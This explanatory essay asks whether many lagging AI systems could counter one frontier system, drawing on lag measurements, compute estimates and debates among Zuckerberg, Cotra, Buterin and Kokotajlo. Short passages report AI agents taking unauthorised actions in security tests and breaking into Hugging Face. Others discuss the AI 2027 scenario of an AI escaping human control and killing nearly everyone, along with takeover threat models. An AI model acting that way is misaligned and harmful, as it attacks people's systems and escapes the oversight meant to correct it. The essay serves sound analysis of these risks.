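# Whether many lagging AI systems combined can counter one frontier system

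## What the question asks and who gives which answer

At any given time, one organisation has the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the others have systems that can do what the best could do some months or years earlier. But there are many of these trailing organisations, and together they may own more computers than the leader. Some company heads, security analysts and researchers on AI risk expect that a large number of weaker systems could counter a single stronger one, while others expect the stronger one to win regardless of the numbers.

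In a simple case, one company (the leader) has the best AI system in the world, and a thousand other companies, universities and governments (the many) have last year's best. Each of the many is weaker than the leader, but together they have more computing power and can run more copies of their systems at once.

The question assumes that the holders of the lagging systems share their results, agree on who does what and hold nothing back, and that every system does what its holder asks. Neither assumption is safe in practice. Rivals distrust one another, and in 2026 agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot took unauthorised actions during security tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. But making both assumptions isolates the issue of strength. If the holders of the lagging systems would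 lose even when perfectly united, no treaty or alliance could save them. If they would win, the remaining problem is getting them to unite, which is very hard.

### Models, weights and compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, describe weights as internal values that a model learns during training and that help determine its responses. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's outputs improve, and the computation this takes is called training compute. Each later use of the finished model takes further computation, called inference compute. A coalition of a thousand owners can run copies of a model on their own machines with hardly any coordination, but training one model across a thousand sites at once requires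 the sites to keep exchanging updates to the weights.

Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta did so in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which is light enough to run on a personal computer, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Griffin and Wagner note that users can alter Glimmer but do not get everything that went into making it. Outsiders can run only open-weight models on their own hardware, where the developer can neither monitor them nor cut them off, so these models are the natural starting point for many of the lagging systems. Developers can also narrow the gap with the leader through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, but only while the leader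 lets others see its system's outputs.

An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools and works step by step through a task such as booking a flight or breaking into a server. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A weaker system's lag is the time since the leading systems first reached its current level. In the example, the lag is one year.

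### Three things "to counter" can mean

The many can counter the leader in three ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

Many lagging systems combined can match a frontier system's results. Suppose the frontier system finds a serious flaw in a program that banks everywhere use. The lagging systems match that result if any one of their copies finds the same flaw in time, even if the others fail, provided somebody can recognise the right answer.

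In one sense, many lagging systems can counter a frontier system if they can stop it from winning a contest. The leader reacts to what they do, but they only need to deny it victory. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, when Hugging Face tried to study the attack, closed commercial tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus treated the attack logs as potentially malicious, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. This is a modest precedent for using a model the defender fully controls against agents from a leading laboratory, because the model only helped to explain a break-in that had already succeeded. Hugging Face chose it because it was available, and the defence did not depend on combining many models.

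Lagging systems can also counter the leader by producing more in total over time. In a decade, they may bring out more useful drugs and working software than the leader, even if its best drug or program is better than anything they can make. A coalition could be far ahead on this measure for ten years and still lose a conflict within hours.

### Collective strength and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways an intellect could far exceed the human one. Katja Grace summarised them in *Superintelligence 5*, written for a reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a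 doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however many of them try and however long they take. The analogy is the gap between humans and other animals.

Bostrom reserved these terms for systems well beyond any that exist. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* judges that corporations come closest to the collective form but still fall short of what he meant by it. The distinction is still useful at lower levels of capability. The dispute is over whether the collective advantage of the many systems in the example can replace the leader's advantage in quality.

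Many lagging systems combined can clearly counter one frontier system on some tasks. Bostrom writes that collective intelligence excels at "problems that can be readily broken into parts", where different workers can pursue the parts at the same time and check each solution separately. Grace gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of a task that lacks this structure. A person who thinks ten times faster finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. She adds that groups must spend effort on communication between their members, and that organisations often react slowly compared with the people in them. But she also counts diversity as an advantage of groups, since a group may hold a range of knowledge and approaches that no single member has.

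The animal comparison is weak evidence for the opposite view, that numbers can't make up for a gap in ability. A larger troop of chimpanzees gets no closer to algebra, but nobody has shown that this year's best model is as far ahead of last year's as a human is of a chimpanzee. The answer depends almost entirely on whether it is.

The history of science offers an uncertain test, because the number of scientists has grown so much. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported, from four lists of important advances, that the number of such advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would mean that the extra people added almost nothing to the total. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many new results, so most work goes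 unread. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A well-run network of AI agents might avoid bad organisation, but a shortage of easy discoveries would slow everyone down, including the leader. The reader did not publish his data in the thread, and one participant remarked that nobody there had evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

Bostrom also distinguished between what each form of superintelligence can do directly and what it can do indirectly. Each form is best at different tasks when acting directly, but all of them can indirectly do the same things, because any of them could eventually build the others. In the example, the many could therefore combine their efforts on research and build a system as good as the leader's, instead of relying on last year's systems forever. They might not have enough time, though, because the leader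 would also keep advancing.

Bostrom calls a lead that leaves no such time a decisive strategic advantage, and defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This is a very high bar. In the discussion that followed *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), readers asked how much more productive AI would have to make a team with a billion-dollar budget before it could outcompete the rest of the world. One estimate was ten thousand times. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output (a billion dollars times ten thousand is ten trillion), and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The gain needed depends on the starting budget, so a company with a hundred times the budget needs a hundredth of the gain.

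Another participant objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone, because it could aim at a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. He granted one exception, which was that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if some narrow resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world. If this happened slowly, it would matter much less, because others would see it coming and adjust.

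### Zuckerberg's balance of power

The best-known recent case for relying on many AI systems is *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 10, 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety." Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when he was in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He also argues that a business that alone had superintelligence would crush its competitors, while a market in which all businesses had it would be livelier than today's.

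In each of these examples, giving everyone the same thing removes the unfairness, and no one in them has only the second-best lawyer. So the examples make a good case against letting one party keep the best system to itself, which Zuckerberg describes as the most dangerous scenario, but they do not establish that a thousand holders of last year's system are safe from the holder of this year's. Elsewhere in the essay he appeals to quantity, writing that police and armies will have more compute than criminals and can use it to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". But he is describing defenders whose models are at least as good as the attackers', and he expects some defenders to have better ones.

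David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied within days in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He likens the proposal to handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth in the hope that the good ones will outshoot the bad. He thinks a stable balance is "far from assured". Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how to keep the peace between what were largely two nuclear powers, and Zuckerberg's world would have billions of players. Even if a balance eventually emerged, Wroe thinks a period of severe cyberattacks and other damage might come first. He also finds it telling that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from the strategy. "Exempts" is a little strong, since Zuckerberg does say in his essay that faster science is the long-run answer. For the near term, though, he asks governments to limit the production of dangerous materials, and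 wide access to AI does not do that.

Wroe is concerned with misuse by some of the many systems and says little about a single leader. He would not accept the assumption that the many act together. If they did, most of his objection would no longer apply, but one part still would. When an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defenders have to succeed every time, a majority of good systems does not automatically stop a few bad ones, and would not automatically stop a single very capable one.

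### A short lead that grows

Zuckerberg himself writes that the balance could fail if an AI system improves itself, because it might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity. Its owner could then outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's compute. If the leader has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as the others, it outweighs all of them together when *s* × *m* is greater than 1 − *s*. With a tenth of the compute, it needs to be more than nine times as efficient. With a hundredth, it needs to be more than 99 times as efficient, so Zuckerberg's factor of one hundred would suffice. This calculation assumes that the intelligence of separate systems simply adds up. If some of it is lost when they are combined, the leader needs a smaller advantage.

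Zuckerberg proposes two remedies. The first is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at about the same time. The second is for them and the cloud companies to build enough computing capacity that most of it can keep serving people's own goals while the rest keeps self-improvement competitive. Both remedies require more than one organisation at the front, so by his account many lagging systems would not be enough.

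Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, analyzes the same danger in terms of time. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished as *Could a company overpower nations*, she begins by observing that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. For example, developers have to use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers use AI to find them. This protection works while both sides have similarly strong systems, and the top few companies have been within months of each other for some years.

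Cotra argues that a lag of the same few months could come to represent a much larger gap. The gap between two companies on the same path is the progress the first one made during the lag. At an ordinary pace, a three-month lag equals three months of progress. If AI systems take over AI research and make it, for illustration, ten times faster, the same lag equals thirty months of progress at the old pace. The second company also speeds up when it reaches the same point, so its lag in calendar time need not grow, but by then the first company has a much stronger system and may be able to use it. Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at that stage would soon have AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems, and that those systems would then be useless as a defence. She says this depends on how fast AI improves.

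Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an outside party verifying both. The first rule would remove the lag. She does not suggest that the rest of the world could live with the lag by pooling its weaker systems.

### Whether the rivals would stand still

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a leading AI that escapes human control and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He argues that this cannot be right in a world that, by the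 scenario's own account, has cured cancer by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can at least put sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings.

Buterin gives rough figures for airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by three, and a mild boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of eighteen, so a virus that each patient would otherwise pass to fifteen people would reach fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The three factors are guesses, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values. A filter that removes a virus from the air works even if the virus's designer was cleverer than the filter's. Buterin expects software to become similarly defensible once developers can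 use AI to find bugs in their code before they release it, though he concedes that an attacker who alone had such a bug-finder would do a lot of damage in the short term. He would give each person a slightly weaker AI that works for them to counter persuasion by a superintelligent system. The defence does not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

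Buterin says this holds only if the leader does not control the forces that provide physical security everywhere, cannot disable everyone's computers at once, and cannot talk people out of defending themselves. He also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. His argument, like Zuckerberg's, therefore depends more on the runner-up than on the many systems further behind. Those systems would make the defences and install them in many places, which is work that is easy to divide among them. Buterin has in mind an AI that has turned against people, but the same reasoning applies to an obedient system with a hostile owner.

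The replies to him were largely about how far behind the leading system a defender could be and still counter it. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that good preparation could foil any particular attack and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. He doubted that such a rival would exist, because he expects power to have concentrated by then. He also thought a six-month lead was probably too big, since the stronger system could think of an attack that the defenders had not considered, or find a way to sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Abram Demski, another researcher in the thread, argued more generally that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any its opponents can list in advance. This is a serious problem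 for a defence that consists of specific countermeasures, though no countermeasure could ever refute the argument.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, disagreed with Kokotajlo about the six months. He argued that large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to roll out and that a takeover would also take years, so a defender who starts half a year late "seems fine". Six months is short compared with the time it takes to build factories and drones, which is Davidson's measure, but very long at the pace of AI research during an explosion of progress, which is Kokotajlo's. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest where the leader has to build something before it can win. An attack on computer networks needs no new factories, so defenders could lose most of the time he is counting on.

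## How far the many are behind the leader

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed over what a rival could still do if it were six months behind. Measured lags in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, depending largely on who counts among the many. A coalition that included the second-best laboratory would have one member close to the frontier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.27 percent in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.02, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A coalition of everyone else is the harder case, and the best systems it could rely on are open-weight models. Most researchers therefore compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, whose weights the developer keeps secret.

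### Measuring a lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to count the days since a leading model first matched or exceeded the lagging model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

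The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. This figure measures only how long ago a model first reached the level that the many have now. Nobody can yet know how long they will need to reach 368.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, evens out the jumps by averaging over many days. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open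 model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, and the average same-day gap in score was eight points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about seven points.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to the time horizons of open and closed models and found the open ones about 4.4 months behind. Time horizons come from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents on software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

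Another method divides each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each step. Across 17 benchmarks, this method puts open models roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions the testers mostly keep to themselves.

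| Estimate | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Daily comparison on the ECI, with near-ties counted as level | 4 months; 8 points |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Data to 1 September 2026 | Trends fitted to METR's time horizons | About 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | Date on which each side first crossed a score | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | Date on which each side first crossed a score | 8–10 months |
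| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days; Amazon Ergo 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from how strictly the models are compared, and Epoch's four months is a lenient reading of the evidence. The lag becomes six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one outright. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on points alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. However, each score has a margin of error of several points, and Epoch's test allows for small differences. Epoch also compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

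The split between public and private benchmarks matters more. Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch thinks it plausible that the makers of open models do this more aggressively than the closed laboratories. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and partly to how poorly benchmarks represent real work. But private benchmarks can also understate the ability of Chinese models, because testers who want to protect their questions often run these models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. The private figure of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too long. It is still probably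 the better guide to a contest between the leader and the many, because that contest would consist of problems that nobody had published in advance.

The lag also varies by skill. The average across the 18 measures in Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, is just under five months and has hardly changed. Open models have gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but have fallen moderately further behind on most other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber tasks.

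Estimates disagree on whether the many are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took in each to match the closed model that began it. They find that the time halved with each era. In the reasoning era, open models took eight and a half months to catch OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six. Three eras are few data points for a trend, and the result for the last era depends on which closed model one starts from. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and also finds a decline, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 for GLM-5.2. Epoch's estimate, however, rose by a month between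 its two reports. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests.

Mozilla calculates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in little more than a year. But a follower that learns from the leader has less to learn as it catches up, which is a good reason not to extend the trends that far.

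### What a lag costs in capability

To judge a contest between the systems, a lag in months has to be converted into a difference in capability. If the leader's time horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then a system that lags by m months has a horizon of H divided by 2^(m/d). With a doubling time of four months, a system four months behind has half the leader's horizon, one eight months behind has a quarter, and one twelve months behind has an eighth.

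Mozilla estimates that closed models handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. If the leader's horizon is 12 hours, a model four months behind has a horizon of six hours, and one eight months behind has a horizon of three. In the running example, where the many lag by a year, their systems have a horizon of an hour and a half. They sometimes succeed at longer tasks, but less than half the time, and less often as the tasks get longer.

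The size of the gap depends on the doubling time, and METR's data have given several values for it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's chart. METR's first estimate of the long-run trend was seven months, while models from 2024 and 2025 alone suggest about three and a half. Mozilla's figure for closed models lies between these. The table gives the share of the leader's horizon that remains.

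| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 5.5 months | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 7 months | 67% | 45% | 30% |

Last year's best model has almost a third of the leader's horizon on the slowest trend, but less than a tenth on the fastest. The doubling time therefore matters about as much as the lag, as Cotra's argument about faster progress implies.

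The measurements are least reliable for the leader. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the new estimates mostly fell within the error margins of the old ones (METR, 2026). But by May the strongest models were finishing so many of the tasks that METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. A test that is too easy hides a lead, because two models that finish nearly everything look alike even if one could do far more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

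The conversion may also overstate the disadvantage that the lag causes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can do, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts from METR's chart implied. If METR's chart overstates the horizons of the leader and the many in the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. But if horizons in real work also double more slowly, the lower rows of the table apply, and the many are closer to the leader than the usual figure of four months suggests.

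### The leader's unreleased models

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leader may be using a better one internally. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If so, Anthropic had a model during those 114 days that no published lag took into account.

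The lag should be increased by the leader's delay between the end of training and release, minus the followers' delay, because Moonshot and Z.ai also need time to release their models. In the extreme case where the followers released at once and the leader waited 114 days, a measured lag of four months would really be almost eight, and the many would have about a quarter of the leader's horizon instead of half.

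The best evidence on such models so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being, on average, about twelve times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Benchmarks give firmer evidence. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

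This acceleration is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors), thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still believe the rate of progress was unchanged, apart from one jump at Mythos. That belief no longer fits the evidence once internal models are included.

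If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor of 1.9, a doubling time of four months would fall to about 2.1 months. A lag of four months would then leave the many with 27 percent of the leader's horizon, and a lag of a year with about 2 percent. Nobody has measured such a speedup in horizons, and the followers would speed up as well once they had similar tools. But METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, thinks the leader knows things that its followers have not yet worked out.

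### What most of the many can run

Many organisations may be free to download Kimi K3, but few of them can run it. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for serving it. vLLM's developers, who make a widely used program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several machines to serve many users at once. Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most of those who have it.

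Mozilla also charted the best open model for each size of machine. The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single graphics card scored 40, 23 points below. The best open model of any size trailed the closed leader by three points. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so the large gaps it found on smaller machines deserve some trust because they are unflattering to open models.

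Small models improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, needs only 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory and can plan a task, use tools and recover when a step fails, according to Financial Express. A coalition with its own data centres could run the strongest open models and be some months behind the leader, while members with one machine each would be closer to a year behind. A one-year lag is a fair assumption for people with ordinary hardware. It overstates the lag of the best open-weight model on public tests, but it is fair for that model too if private tests are the better guide and the leader has capabilities it hasn't released.

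### How distillation shortens the lag

A lag of a few months is short given how much less computation the followers use. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148 points in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training. GPT-5 had reached 150 points the previous August with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, but the followers do get close with a fraction of the computation. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one laboratory usually makes an advance and sells the result, then the others work out what it did and build it into their own models. Distillation makes it easier to copy an advance in this way.

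To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, stores the answers, including the steps it took if those are visible, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer pays for the answers but skips most of the expensive trial and error that the stronger model's owner needed to get a model that answers well. However, the new model can learn only what the answers contain, so a model that relies on distillation alone will tend to stay behind the one it copies.

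Companies openly distill their own models, as Meta did when it made Glimmer from its larger Muse Spark 1.2. The dispute is about distilling another company's model. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla's report describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown". Raschka dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, and by 17 July Artificial Analysis had already given Kimi K3 a score of 57, against 60 for Fable 5. Unless Moonshot had access before the release, it had at most 38 days to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That could be enough for a late stage of training, but it is hard to see how Moonshot could have built the whole model that way.

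Zuckerberg defends the practice in general and wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". The many would benefit from such a rule, but the leader could still stop selling its best model.

Nobody has measured what the lag would then be. Much of the catching-up would continue, since researchers would still publish papers and change employers, and followers could keep the answers they had already collected. They could also distil the runner-up's model if it was still on sale. Their lag behind the leader would then be the runner-up's lag plus their own lag behind the runner-up. If the runner-up withdrew its model too, the followers would have to make each advance themselves, with only rumours of what was possible. The lag would almost certainly grow, and outsiders could no longer measure it.

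Withdrawal would be expensive for a company that depends on sales. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in yearly revenue since it released its coding agent in May 2025. A leader can get part of the benefit more cheaply by waiting longer before each release, because outsiders can't distil a model they have no access to. The full lag is roughly the time the leader keeps a model to itself plus the time followers need to catch up after its release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1, the time after release was 64 days. If Anthropic had first kept Fable 5.1 to itself for 114 days, the full lag would have been 178 days, or about six months. Cotra's proposed rule, that companies must sell any model they use internally, would eliminate the wait before release and reduce the lag to the time followers need to catch up.

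## How much computing power the many hold, and whether they could train with it jointly

If the many are some months or a year behind, they have to make up for it in quantity, mainly of computing power, which limits both how many copies of a model they can run and how large a model they could train together. On paper they have far more of it than the leader, since at the end of 2025 no single developer used more than about a seventh of the world's AI compute. But cloud companies had rented out much of the rest, some of it to the leading developers, and nobody had trained a model near the frontier on computers with many different owners.

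### Who has the chips

AI chips differ in power, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take months to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The table shows median estimates for five developers from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and each developer's share of 16 million.

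| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch infers the totals from electricity capacity and spending. Cloud companies also run the developers' models for their own customers, and including or excluding those machines can change an estimate by 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Still, on these figures everyone else together had about eight times as much compute as OpenAI and twelve times as much as Anthropic.

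By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost everything they used. If the leader rents its chips, the owners could in principle refuse to renew its leases, which might weaken it more than any number of lagging systems could. The owners will have less of this leverage if OpenAI and Anthropic buy their own machines, as both reportedly want to do.

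So far, compute has moved towards the leading developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025, and about half of what SpaceXAI had used. If Anthropic is the leader, such a deal gives the leader more compute and leaves the many with that much less.

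Much of the remaining compute is already in use. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, and outsiders estimated in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, has OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states own most of that hardware. Epoch also thinks some of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers and to running open-weight models, demand for which may be surging, but it does not estimate their share.

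China had about as much compute as OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025. That is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is very uncertain.

Home computers would add little. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins on computers that people lend to it. It peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A frontier data centre such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can apply more than a hundred times as much computing power to training a model.

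### The running example in numbers

Suppose the leader has 10 percent of all compute and the many have the other 90 percent. They can free 30 percent of theirs for the common effort. Their model is a year old and cheaper to run, so one attempt at a task costs them a fifth of what it costs the leader. The compute ratio, which is the number of attempts the many can afford for each attempt the leader makes, is then

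0.9 × 0.3 × 5 / 0.1 = 13.5.

These values are illustrative, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of compute | 10% | OpenAI 10–15%; Anthropic about 7% |
| Share held by the many | 90% | All other compute, including that of rival frontier developers |
| Part of it they can use | 30% | The five largest owners hold 71%, leaving 29% of the world total |
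| Cost of one attempt | One fifth of the leader's | An assumption |

The usable share of the many's compute is the hardest figure to estimate. If the leader rented only from the five largest owners, the 29 percent that those five do not hold would be about a third of the compute outside the leader's control. This is close to the 30 percent in the example, but the match is more coincidence than confirmation, since the leading developers also use some of those machines and some of the big owners might join the coalition. The ratio would fall to 4.5 if the many could free only a tenth of their compute, and rise to 22.5 if they could free half.

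Price lists are poor evidence of what an attempt costs, because prices include the seller's profit, while the leader pays only its own costs. A lagging model can also be large, as the hardware needed for Kimi K3 shows. If such a model costs as much to run as the leader's, the ratio is only 2.7.
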